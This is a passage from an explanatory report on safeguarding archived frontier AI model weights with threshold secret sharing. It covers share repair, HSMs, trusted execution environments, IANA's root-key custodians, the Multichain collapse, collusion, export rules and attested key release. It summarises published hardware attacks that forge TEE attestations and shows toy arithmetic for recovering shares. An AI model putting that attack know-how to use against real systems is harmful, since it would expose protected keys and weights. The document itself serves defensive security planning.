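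This matters less for a random key than the phrase "fully breaks" in the paper's abstract suggests. With a threshold of six, an attacker who collected a product rounded to five bits from each of six countries would have 30 bits in total. Those bits would place the key within about a fifth of its range, which is equivalent to learning 2.4 bits of it.

Shared weights are more exposed, because even part of a model has some value. If 26 of the 256 bits in every block leaked from six custodians, rounding would reveal about 23 bits of each block, or 9% of the weights. But the attacker would have to extract about 100 gigabytes from each custodian, which is more like ordinary theft than leakage through power consumption.

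Real measurements are also noisy. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hoffmann and Simkin showed that some leakage attacks still work when random noise replaces a constant fraction of the leaked bits. Gupta and Mahdavifar (2025) study such noise for a wide class of schemes in *On the Security of Linear Secret Sharing with General Noisy Side-Channel Leakage*. Nobody appears to have measured how much a real device leaks about a Shamir share during a repair. Custodians with 32-byte shares can keep the risk small by using the shares rarely, on offline computers in a guarded room.

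### HSMs protect shares but may not be able to repair them

A hardware security module is the obvious place for a 32-byte share. It typically erases its keys if someone tries to open it, and it can hold a key that never leaves the device.

If a share cannot leave its hardware security module (HSM), repair is both more necessary and more difficult. The custodian has no backup, so a failed circuit or a false tamper alarm destroys the share. The other custodians then have to help, but their shares may be locked in similar modules. Each helper has to multiply its share by a public number, split the product at random and send out the parts. PKCS #11, the usual programming interface for HSMs, has commands to encrypt, sign and derive new keys, but no standard command for this calculation.

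A module's owner cannot safely add a repair function by letting an ordinary computer do part of the computation. If the computer chose the random parts, it could work out the share from what the module returned. The module would have to generate the random numbers itself and encrypt each part for its recipient before releasing it. It would also have to require approval from several people, or an intruder on the connected computer could order a repair for an impostor.

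Some manufacturers sell modules that run customers' programs inside the protected device. The repair arithmetic is short enough to run there, but custodians would need to check whether the module's security certificate covers the added program. A custodian can instead keep its share encrypted and use the module to protect the decryption key. The share is then unprotected on a working computer during each repair, which is acceptable if that computer is offline and the custodian destroys it afterwards.

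Standards offer little help with repair. FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic modules from 2001, allows people to carry keys into or out of the more secure modules as separate components, provided that an incomplete set reveals nothing about the key. That covers splitting a key for transport but not computing on the pieces. The US standards agency, NIST, published a report on threshold schemes in 2019 and the first draft of a call for such schemes in 2023. The call invites researchers to submit designs for study but does not certify them, so it gives custodians no approved repair command to request from manufacturers.

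### TEEs can do the arithmetic but trust whoever has the machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is more flexible because it runs ordinary programs. It is a region of a processor meant to hide code and data from the machine's operator. Wilke (2025) explains that access restrictions keep other software out, while memory encryption is meant to stop physical attacks. A TEE can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running.

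In principle, attestation could let custodians who distrust one another check that the others are running the agreed repair program. They could also require that program to erase the old share after every refresh. Without attestation, no custodian can prove that it erased its old share.

Cheap physical attacks have undermined this idea. In 2025, KU Leuven announced that its researchers had extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers with a device costing less than 50 euros. The attack, Battering RAM, required limited physical access to the server's motherboard. Intel and AMD had blocked the team's earlier attack in software, but the new one exploited the underlying hardware.

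Battering RAM and a similar attack called WireTap worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, works on the newest servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

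Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that signs attestations from a fully updated Intel server. They could use it to issue valid-looking attestations for programs that ran without protection, including AI workloads that were supposed to use Nvidia's protected mode. They also broke the latest version of AMD's TEE, SEV-SNP.

One target was Secret, a blockchain network in which every validating machine holds the same master key, so breaking into one machine exposed the whole network. If each machine had held only a Shamir share, the same attack would have yielded one share.

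The manufacturers consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its earlier position on physical attacks, and it told the researchers that a processor update could not fix the memory encryption in current chips. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates released in December 2025 against a different attack that requires physical access, although AMD considers that attack out of scope too.

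Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, a 2026 software attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and change memory protected by SEV-SNP and forge attestations. It worked every time. Another software attack, PowerHooK, recovered bytes of AES keys from power readings, so partial leakage is a practical concern. AMD replied that the attack exploited known vulnerabilities. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from a TEE.

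Chuang and colleagues mention two defences, which are checking that a machine is in a secure data centre and accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. These help a customer who trusts the data centre, but they do not help eight countries check on the ninth, which keeps its machine in its own building and could forge an attestation that it had erased its old share. The same weakness affects any plan to release the key only to attested machines. A TEE still adds protection against a custodian's junior staff or remote intruders, as long as nobody relaxes the room's physical security because of it.

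### Random numbers that someone can guess

A bad random number generator produces shares that look normal. In 2008, the developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, disclosed that a faulty change made two years earlier had limited its encryption software to about 32,000 different keys of each type and size, few enough for an attacker to list them all.

The same fault in a dealer's computer would let one custodian find the release key alone. Custodian 2 in the small example holds 2, which is 7 + 3·2 + 5·4 modulo 31. If it can guess the coefficients 3 and 5, it subtracts 26 modulo 31 and gets the secret, 7. In a six-of-nine scheme with 32,000 possible sets of coefficients, a custodian would get one candidate key from each set and could quickly test them all on the encrypted file. Public commitments would not reveal the problem, because the shares would still all fit one polynomial.

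Creating the key jointly reduces this risk, since one contributor with good random numbers can make the total unpredictable, but it helps little if all the contributors use the same faulty device. A dealer can also add together numbers from several independent sources. Dice are slow but easy to inspect. A 256-bit number takes 100 throws, so the five random coefficients in a six-of-nine scheme would take 500.

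### Forgotten copies and ageing media

Automatic backups can create accidental copies of a share, and solid-state drives can keep old data that ordinary overwriting does not reach. A custodian should therefore never store an unencrypted share on a general-purpose computer, and should physically destroy the media it used to store shares.

Large organisations sometimes dispose of drives without erasing them. In 2022, Morgan Stanley's wealth management business agreed to pay a $35 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of hard drives and servers, and some were resold with customers' data still on them. A discarded drive with a key share on it would be harder to spot than one full of customer records, because 32 random bytes have no recognisable content.

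Storage media also fail with age. The industry standard for solid-state drives requires a worn-out consumer drive to keep its data for only one year without power. A medium may also outlast the machines that can read it. In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on special laser discs, and by the early 2000s so few working players remained that researchers had to build software to imitate the original system.

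A key share can avoid most of this because it fits on paper. With Pedersen's commitments, the custodian has to keep two 32-byte numbers, which take 128 hexadecimal characters to write down. The sheet should also record the custodian's position, the modulus, the threshold and the date of the last refresh, so that a successor can use the share without the original software. If the custodian keeps sealed copies in two separate vaults, the share would survive a fire at either one. The custodian has to treat both vaults as possible targets for theft, and destroy both copies after a refresh.

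Terabyte-sized shares do not fit on paper, so custodians have to store them on drives. They have to check the data regularly for damage, move it to new drives every few years, and destroy the old ones.

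## Running custody among several organisations for years

With a six-of-nine threshold, a thief needs six shares but may not need six separate break-ins. If six custodians use the same device or software, or answer to the same government, one flaw or one order can expose all six shares. Assuming independent thefts and yearly refreshes, the chance of a thief collecting six shares within ten years came to about one in 87,000. A 1% chance that somebody exploits a product all nine custodians use raises the risk to about one in 100. Adding more custodians with the same product would not lower this risk.

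A better test is the smallest number of people, suppliers or governments that together control t shares. By this test, Forethought's nine countries look less independent. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance and would need only one more country to decrypt the weights.

### The volunteers behind the internet's root key

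The internet's domain name system translates names such as example.org into addresses. One key at its root authenticates the keys below it, which lets computers check that an answer is genuine. IANA, run by an affiliate of the internet body ICANN, has used such a key since 2010 at two guarded sites in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

Two groups of outside volunteers help IANA use and recover the root key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of a site's seven "crypto officers" must help whenever IANA uses the key. Each officer keeps the physical key to a deposit box in the site's safe, and the box contains a smart card that helps activate the HSM. Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, each keep one share of a key that decrypts backups of the root key. Recovery takes five of the seven. The volunteers must come from separate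 organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists current recovery key share holders from six countries, including China and the United States.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people, including two internal witnesses, for an ordinary signing ceremony. Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room or the safe room, and staff follow a script. IANA then publishes the evidence, which for *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) includes the annotated script, the logs, footage from three cameras and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. Custodians of model weights could do the same for a repair, as long as the cameras cannot see the secret numbers involved.

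The crypto officers' threshold depends on locks and witnesses more than on mathematics, because their cards never leave IANA's premises. The policy publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344. If the officers cannot travel, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the boxes that hold the cards and film themselves doing so.

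Something close to this happened in April 2020, when the pandemic stopped travel. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported that four officers sent in the keys to their boxes and staff stood in for them. The Register (2020) reported that the ceremony covered nine months instead of the usual three because nobody knew when the next could take place. IANA announced these changes openly, and they kept the system running. But for one day, one organisation's employees held everything they needed to use the key. Custodians who split a release key because they distrust one another cannot accept this fallback, so each should keep its share on its own premises.

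They also lack IANA's last resort, which is to generate and publish a new root key if the old one cannot be recovered. A new key would not decrypt a file encrypted with the old one.

### A share that nobody could find

Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher and one of the seven recovery holders, died in April 2021. He kept his share in a secret place, as the role required, and neither IANA nor his family knew where. Kim Davies, who heads IANA, described the search at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). IANA had no emergency contact for him and found his relatives only because they were giving press interviews. After months of probate, the family traced the share to a bank in New York. They flew there, and the bank drilled open his deposit box. The bag IANA sealed in 2010 was still intact.

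Davies told the workshop that recovery needed four of the seven shares, but IANA's written procedure required five. With one share missing, the group could lose only one more and still recover, whereas Davies's figure implied it could lose two. Custodians who rarely use a threshold can easily misremember it.

IANA could not issue new shares during the pandemic, because that required all seven holders to meet. Share repair would have suited this case well, because any five of the other six holders could have rebuilt the missing share for a successor. The shares would then have needed a refresh, since the original's location was unknown. IANA's procedures include no such method. Once Davies had the share, it went into a safe at ICANN's office until a new holder took over in 2022, so ICANN temporarily held a share that its rules reserve for outsiders.

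Under the 2022 procedure, holders are asked to name an emergency contact and to keep records of where their share is. At the workshop, Steve Crocker, a former chair of ICANN's board, suggested also encrypting a note of each share's location so that several people have to cooperate to read it.

One of seven shares became unreachable in about 14 years, which is a loss rate of roughly 1% per share per year. This matches the lower of the two rates in the earlier calculation, but a single case is weak evidence.

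Turnover is much more common than loss. Of the 21 volunteers who started in 2010, 17 have left, and IANA's list shows 19 replacements in all. About one position in 18 has changed hands each year. At the same rate, one of nine custodians would have to replace its responsible official about every two years. IANA keeps 12 vetted reserves to fill vacancies.

Under IANA's procedure, a retiring recovery holder hands the sealed bag to the new holder. CHURP warns about this kind of handover. The sealed bag offers some protection against copying, and IANA reissued all the recovery cards in April 2024. Custodians with 32-byte shares can more easily refresh them at every handover.

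### Proving that a share still exists

IANA takes an inventory of the recovery shares every year. According to its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, each holder typically sends a photograph of the share with a secret phrase IANA has provided. The phrase rules out an old photograph, but a picture of a sealed bag does not show that the card inside works. In 2021, Davies said that IANA had not seen the holders since 2010 and that smart cards do not last forever. Holders must now bring their cards to a ceremony every five years for testing or replacement, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*.

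Custodians who have public commitments can test a share from a distance. The cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a suitable method in 1989. In the small example, custodian 4 has the share 6, whose public value is 13⁶ = 89 (mod 311). It proves that it still knows the 6 as follows:

1. Custodian 4 draws a random number, say 10, and sends the others 13¹⁰ = 126.
2. The others reply with a random number of their own, say 3.
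3. Custodian 4 multiplies its share by 3, adds 10 and sends the result, 28.
4. The others check that 13²⁸ equals 126 · 89³. Both are 140.

Someone who had lost the 6 could prepare a correct answer to only one of the 31 possible challenges. The 28 does not reveal the share, because the others do not know the 10 that custodian 4 added. But custodian 4 must draw a new number each time. If it used 10 again and the challenge was 4, it would send 3, and the others could subtract 28 from 3 modulo 31 to get its share, 6.

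A similar proof works for Pedersen's commitments. It detects a lost or damaged share but not a stolen copy, and the custodian has to take its share out of storage to produce the proof. The sensible time to run the test is just before the yearly refresh, when the share is coming out anyway and the other custodians can still repair it if the test fails.

### Everyone's hardware from one company

In April 2023, IANA learned that the only maker of its HSMs was leaving the business. IANA had chosen the devices partly because no other viable product met the highest US certification level. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023), the HSMs had no function for moving the root key to another maker's device.

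Verisign, which manages the key that signs the root zone day to day, depended on the same supplier, as Mitchell reported in *Root Zone KSK Rollover and HSM Update* (2023). IANA had just generated a new root key on the old devices. According to ICANN slides on the website of NOG.fi, a Finnish group of network operators, it later abandoned that key and generated another in 2024. Both organisations then moved to HSMs from Thales, so they again share a supplier. Verisign's *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* dates its switch to 1 July 2025.

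IANA could replace its signing key because it had time to publish a new one. Nine countries with shares locked inside discontinued modules would have to repair or reshare them onto other devices before too many of the modules failed. A six-of-nine scheme can lose three shares, so no more than three countries should use the same model of device. The same limit makes sense for software, as the theft from Chainflip showed.

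### The League of Entropy's quarterly handovers

The League of Entropy publishes random numbers that nobody should be able to predict, for uses such as drawing lots. Its members hold shares of a signing key, and each random number comes from a signature they make jointly. The League has 15 independent organisations, according to drand, the project that provides its software. drand's partner page does not give the threshold, the number of members who would have to collude to predict future numbers.

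League of Entropy members evaluate and vote on newcomers every quarter, as Romailler explained in *The League of Entrophy welcomes Quantum Resistant Ledger (QRL)* (2020). Candidates must first show on a test network that they can run the software reliably. The members then add them by resharing, which keeps the key the same, so people who check the random numbers do not have to change anything. League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* sets out a programme of quarterly resharing ceremonies through 2026.

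The League's members are only partly independent. They must use varied infrastructure, but they all run drand, and the association that looks after the League also maintains drand, according to League of Entropy's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography*.

The League has an advantage over an archive because its members use their shares constantly, so a lost share is soon noticed when its holder stops contributing. Custodians of frozen weights could get some of this practice with a second key that protects only a test file. They could repair, refresh and release that key every quarter, with new staff taking part, and leave the real shares in their vaults except for the yearly refresh.

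### Multichain: many shares, one account

Multichain ran bridges, services that move cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another. It protected customers' funds with a method that is supposed to split a private key among many parties, who must cooperate to use it.

On 21 May 2023, Chinese police arrested Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, at home. They seized computers, phones, hardware wallets and written recovery phrases, according to International Business Times' *MultiChain Halts Operations, Details CEO's Disappearance And Fund Transfers*, which draws on the company's statement. The rest of the team then found it could no longer get into the servers that operated the split key. Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that all of them ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else could access.

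In early July 2023, somebody moved about $126 million out of Multichain's bridges, and another $103 million followed the next week. Multichain then shut down. Bridge Incident Registry's *Multichain 2023 abnormal MPC asset outflows* still lists the question of who controlled the transfers as unresolved.

The cryptography does not appear to have failed. The threshold was a number of servers, and one person had the login for all of them. Customers could not have discovered this from the blockchain, where a signature looks the same whether its shares come from many companies or one account. Custodians of model weights have the same problem, because the proof that a share exists does not show who controls it. They would need to inspect one another's premises and find out who can log in to each system.

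### Collusion that leaves no trace

Any six of the nine countries can rebuild the release key at any time by combining their shares on a laptop. This would not change the other three countries' shares or the encrypted file, so those three might learn of it only if someone visibly used the model. Even then, they could not tell who was responsible, because any six shares produce the same key.

IANA keeps the backups that its recovery holders' shares unlock in guarded sites, so five holders who met in secret could not use their shares without getting into a site. Custodians could likewise leave the encrypted weights with hosts outside the group of nine, and those hosts would notice a request for the file. This helps only if no colluding country already has a copy, and it gives the hosts some power to obstruct an approved release.

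Published work on traceable secret sharing addresses a narrower problem, identifying a few custodians who sell their shares and want to stay anonymous. Suppose two custodians hide their shares in a device that returns the secret to anyone who enters a third share. An investigator enters custodian 3's share, 30, and gets 7. The investigator then adds 1 to the share, which gives 0 modulo 31, enters that, and gets 8. The answer rose by 1, so the device must multiply custodian 3's share by 1 when it computes the secret. This multiplier depends on whose shares are combined, and it is 1 only when the other two belong to custodians 1 and 2. If custodians 1 and 5 had leaked their shares, the second answer would have been 29.

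A device built from leaked shares may be designed to give some wrong answers, and an investigator may need to convince a court. A scheme called traceable contributory secret sharing addresses both problems for the decryption keys of AI models that several organisations serve jointly. According to OwnYourAI's *TCSS*, a summary by a firm that sells AI consulting, the scheme needs about 62 queries to identify ten leakers from a device that answers correctly only 60% of the time. It also produces a proof of guilt that anyone can check. The scheme has no dealer, so no dealer who knows every share can build such a device and blame someone else.

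Tracing might deter one country from selling its share. It cannot identify six that rebuild the key and pass on only the key.

### Would more custodians help?

At the ICANN workshop, Crocker asked how anyone had settled on seven holders. He proposed estimating how likely holders are to collude and how likely they are to be absent, then choosing the numbers to match. He noted that ICANN had data on absences but none on collusion. In a rough calculation years earlier, he had found that the protection people might want would require far larger groups.

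Suppose, for illustration, that each custodian has a 5% chance of joining a plot and a 10% chance of being unavailable for an approved release. In a six-of-nine scheme, enough custodians would join the plot about once in 870,000 cases, and too few would be available for an approved release about once in 120. Bringing these risks below one in a billion and one in 10,000 respectively, two of the targets Crocker mentioned, would require at least 19 custodians with a threshold of 11. Even that estimate is optimistic because it assumes custodians decide independently, whereas conspirators recruit one another.

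Computing power is no obstacle to larger groups of custodians. *How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys* (Garg, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) presents a backup system for valuable keys that are rarely used, such as one a cryptocurrency exchange needs once a year. With 100 custodians and a threshold of 67, creating a backup takes ten seconds and recovery takes less than two milliseconds.

Each custodian has an online part and an offline part. Recovery requires the offline part, but creating a backup does not, so the vault can stay closed during backups no matter how many users the system has. The system also gives users continuing assurance that the custodians still have their keys, which serves the same purpose as IANA's inventory. It can also refresh the shares.

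Getting 67 organisations to agree and open their vaults would take time on top of the two milliseconds. The system also recovers a key by producing a signature with it, so custodians would have to adapt the system before using it to decrypt weights. Repair would become laborious too, since reduced enrolment takes 2,278 messages at a threshold of 67. The hardest part would be finding 100 custodians with separate suppliers, staff and governments. For frontier weights, nine or 15 organisations that are separate in these ways would be safer than 100 that rent servers from the same few companies.

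### Courts, police and export rules

A government can order a custodian in its territory to hand over a key share, or forbid the custodian to take part in a release. Secret sharing limits the effect of one such order if the shares are in different countries. Multichain's shares were effectively in one place, so the company lost access to everything when one man was arrested. IANA's volunteers live around the world, but both of its sites are in the United States, under the jurisdiction of the same courts.

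In a six-of-nine scheme, a government that can compel six custodians can open the archive, and one that can compel four can keep it shut. No country should therefore have authority over more than three. Forethought's plan meets this condition on paper because each country has one share. A group of private custodians might not meet it if most were American companies.

Two US cases suggest that government pressure could lead a custodian to refuse to join a release, even if the custody agreement never mentioned such pressure, although neither case involved stored shares. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government early access to the most capable models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1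 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 merely because the government asked.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

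It is unclear whether such rules would cover one share of a release key. IANA expects no general restrictions on carrying a recovery card across a border, since the card holds only part of a key. But the root key only signs data, while a release key unlocks a model that a government may want to keep in the country. Under US export regulations adopted in 2016, sending unclassified technology abroad in end-to-end encrypted form does not count as an export if certain conditions are met. Sending a decryption key can require the same permission as sending the technology itself, if the sender knows that it will give someone unauthorised access. One share cannot decrypt anything by itself, but a regulator might treat the sixth share to leave the country differently from the first.

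Each repair or refresh raises this problem again, because it sends new numbers across borders. A government that objected to the arrangement could refuse permission for repairs without touching existing shares, and the archive would become unrecoverable after the fourth loss. The custodians should therefore obtain permission for repairs, refreshes and changes of custodian before the dealer creates the first share, though a later government could still withdraw it.

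## Releasing the weights and what custody protects afterwards

Custodians can repair and refresh their shares for decades without assembling the secret. But to use the model, they normally have to let a machine decrypt the weights. Anyone who gets into that machine can then copy them without asking any custodian.

### A release step by step

Suppose that six of the nine countries in Forethought's project agree to open an archived model that fills 1 terabyte (TB), and that they have split its release key. A simple release would go like this:

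1. The six countries agree on the purpose, the site, the machines, the software and how long the weights may stay there.
2. Each country takes its share out of storage and delivers it to a machine at the site.
3. The machine checks the shares against the public commitments and calculates the release key.
4. A host supplies the encrypted file and the machine decrypts it. At 5 gigabytes (GB) per second, this takes a little over three minutes.
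5. The machine loads the weights into the memory of its AI chips and starts the model.

The threshold matters only until the third step. From then on, the site's administrators can copy the key or the weights, and the six countries cannot take back a copy.

The mathematics also cannot enforce what the countries agreed in the first step, because a share delivered for a three-day safety study works equally well for any other purpose.

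### Applying the key without assembling it

Threshold decryption lets the custodians use their shares without handing them over. It requires a key pair of the kind they can create through distributed key generation. In the small example, the private key is 7 and the public key is 13⁷ = 224 (mod 311).

Say the release key is 50. The developer's machine encrypts it by drawing a random number, here 3, and storing two results:

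- 13³ = 20
- 50 · 224³ = 50 · 195 = 109 (mod 311)

Working modulo 311, someone who knew the private key could calculate 20⁷ = 195 and divide 109 by it to get the release key, 50. The custodians can calculate 195 together, with the same method that Kintsugi's recovery nodes use. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 each raise 20 to the power of their share, and the machine combines the results.

The machine now has the release key but not the private key or anyone's share. Each custodian can also attach a proof that it used its real share, similar to the proof that a share still exists, so that false answers can be detected.

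This is an advantage if one key pair protects several models, because opening one leaves the others locked. The custodians can also keep their shares for the next release. But it doesn't protect the model they have just opened, whose weights are as readable as if the six countries had pooled their shares. The public key also remains vulnerable to future quantum computers.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

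The custodians can try to keep the site's administrators away from the weights by sending the key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) that proves what software it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the encrypted weights sit in ordinary storage and a separate key service holds the decryption key:

1. The program in the TEE opens a secure channel to the key service.
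2. It sends an attestation that includes a one-time public key.
3. The key service checks the attestation.
4. If the software is on the approved list, the service encrypts the decryption key with the one-time public key and sends it back.

Only the TEE can read the reply. It then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. The weights still exist there in readable form, but the machine's operator should not be able to see them.

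The key service is a weak point in this design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a company's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and edits the key service's rules to gain access. They suggest keeping the service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when someone needs to decrypt the weights.

With a split key, each of six countries could check the attestation itself and send its part of the threshold decryption encrypted for the TEE. An attacker would then have to change the rules in six countries. The published design has only one key service, so the custodians would need someone to build and review this combination.

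In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification for attested key release. It is for developers who want to run their models on customers' machines without giving customers the weights. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the model's developer and a custodian sign a list of approved software, and the custodian runs the service that releases the key. The service sends a fresh challenge for each request, so an old attestation cannot be reused. In Siddique's test, the service released a key to the approved software and refused it to a modified version.

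That test used made-up attestations and a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The public test suite has 91 cases but skips the cryptographic checks on AI chips.

An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so a frontier model with 1 TB of weights would need at least 13 of them, and the chips would have to exchange data constantly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of those connections out of their paper.

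The custodians also have to trust the approved program, because an attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. Siddique points out that a program with a function for exporting weights still has that function after approval. All six countries should therefore inspect the source code. They also need to know that the program in the TEE matches that code, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that gives every party an identical file, which they can compare. When someone finds a flaw in an approved version, the custodians have to remove that version from the list, or an attacker could run it to obtain the key.

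Measuring the model for attestation would add little time compared with getting six governments to agree. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that this one-time measurement took 58 to 65 seconds for three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the time grew in proportion to parameter count, a trillion-parameter model would take about two hours.

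Companies already sell such services. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses confidential computing to hide customers' data from itself and from cloud providers, as Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Hiding weights from a government that owns the building is harder, because someone with physical access can use cheap equipment to extract the key that signs attestations. The Weight Custody Manifest cannot distinguish a genuine attestation from a forgery signed with that key. For custody among governments, a TEE is worth having as a second barrier inside a room that all of them guard.

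### Running the model while its weights stay hidden

With secure multi-party computation, the threshold would still apply while the model runs. The custodians would hold shares of the weights themselves and calculate the model's answers from those shares.

Suppose one of the weights is 7 and the model multiplies it by an input of 2. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 double their shares, 15, 2 and 30, to get 30, 4 and 29 modulo 31. Combining these with the usual multipliers gives 3·30 − 3·4 + 29 = 107 = 14 (mod 31), which is 7·2. In a real model, the custodians would add up thousands of such products and keep the total split into shares, since anyone who saw the 14 could work out the 7.

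The next layer is harder because its inputs are hidden too. If each custodian multiplies its share of a weight by its share of an input, the results lie on a polynomial of degree four instead of two. Determining that polynomial takes five custodians, who have to exchange more messages to return to the original degree. In general, this standard method needs 2t−1 custodians for a threshold of t. A threshold of six would require 11, but Forethought's project has nine. Other protocols work with higher thresholds, but they require more preparation and offer only computational security.

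Homomorphic encryption needs only one machine and no exchange of messages during the calculation, but the fastest recent systems encrypt the user's prompt, not the weights. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system that runs the language model Llama 3 on encrypted prompts. They state that their server holds the weights in readable form and that they do not try to protect them. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also encrypts only the prompt. Encrypting the weights as well would slow the calculation further, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

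Multi-party systems can hide both. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure AI services, credits a system called PUMA with the first test on a 7-billion-parameter model. *FuseFSS* (2026) presents a faster method for two servers, tested on the much smaller BERT-large, which has about 340 million parameters. These are the measured times (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Source | Model | What stays hidden | Hardware or parties | Time |
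|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Models to Services*, on PUMA | 7 billion parameters | Prompt and weights | Three parties | About 5 minutes per generated token |
| *FuseFSS* | BERT-large | Prompt and weights | Two servers, one GPU each | About 3 seconds for 128 tokens |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Prompt only | One H100 | 366 seconds for 128 tokens |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Prompt only | One H100 | 94.5 seconds for 128 tokens |
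| You and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Prompt only | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds for 128 tokens |

A frontier model with a trillion parameters is about 3,000 times as large as BERT-large. If running time and key size grew in proportion, which is a crude assumption, the two-server method would take about two and a half hours to process 128 tokens and use up around 110 TB of specially prepared keys. The servers need new keys for every run. Writing a long answer would take many such runs, although a model can reuse some of its earlier calculations. *Cachemir* (2026) applies this reuse to homomorphic encryption, and the largest model in its tests also had 8 billion parameters.

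More parties make it slower still. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports tests on two small networks in which going from two parties to five raised the time from under a second to several seconds, even without network delay. Nine governments in different parts of the world would also have to wait for messages to cross oceans at every layer.

But the one-chip time for the Llama model fell by almost three quarters between September and November 2026, and today's limits may not last as long as a 20-year archive. Custodians who hold shares of the weights could adopt such a method without assembling the model. Custodians who split only the release key would first have to decrypt the file on one machine or run the decryption jointly as a multi-party computation.

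Multi-party computation removes the need for one machine to hold the full weights, but any six custodians could still collude, pool their shares and recover the weights.

### A working model that nobody holds in full

Long and colleagues accept weaker protection in return for nearly normal speed. In their Unextractable Protocol Models, each participant runs a few consecutive layers of the model, and neighbouring participants keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out.

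Suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one participant multiplies its result by 6 before passing it to the next, which multiplies it by 5. Together they multiply by 30. If they choose the factor 2, the first weight doubles to 12 and the second halves to 2.5, so together they still multiply by 30. A thief who combines the old 6 with the new 2.5 gets 15 instead. Changing the weights this way therefore protects pieces of a running model roughly as refresh protects shares, except that each piece is still a readable part of the model.

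Long and colleagues also estimate how likely an attacker is to collect a matching set by repeatedly leaving and rejoining. If the attacker controls a fraction p of the computers, each of the S stages has R replicas, and the weights change T times, the probability is about

(T − 2) · (3pR)^S

The 3 appears because participants know the latest change and can use it to match pieces from neighbouring periods. Suppose the attacker controls one computer in a thousand, and the model has 20 stages with ten replicas each. Even after a billion changes, the attacker's chance of success would be about 3 in 10²². Without the changes, the attacker would almost certainly collect all 20 stages within 1,000 random assignments.

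A group of nine countries does not fit these assumptions. If each country ran one ninth of the model, six colluding countries would always hold six matching stages, however often the weights changed, and would have to retrain only the missing third. All nine would also have to take part whenever the model ran, unless other countries held replicas of the missing stages, and those replicas would give colluders more of the model.

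An attacker who sees the data passing between stages also has a shortcut. If the same input goes through the model before and after a series of changes, the attacker can compare the two results and calculate how to match the old and new pieces. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent, but their experiments ran on a single machine, not against real attackers on a network.

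The method is more promising for a model that has not been trained yet, because it also works during training. A model trained this way from the start need never exist as a complete file, which would avoid the problem of the developer keeping copies. In tests on three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, the final error stayed within 0.01 of that of ordinary training. The largest of the three had about 1.5 billion parameters, so nobody knows yet whether the method works at frontier scale.

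The secrecy would be a disadvantage for some purposes. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect the weights or disable the model, which rules out some safety evaluations and could help people who want to run a harmful service.

### An archive, a single opening and a daily service

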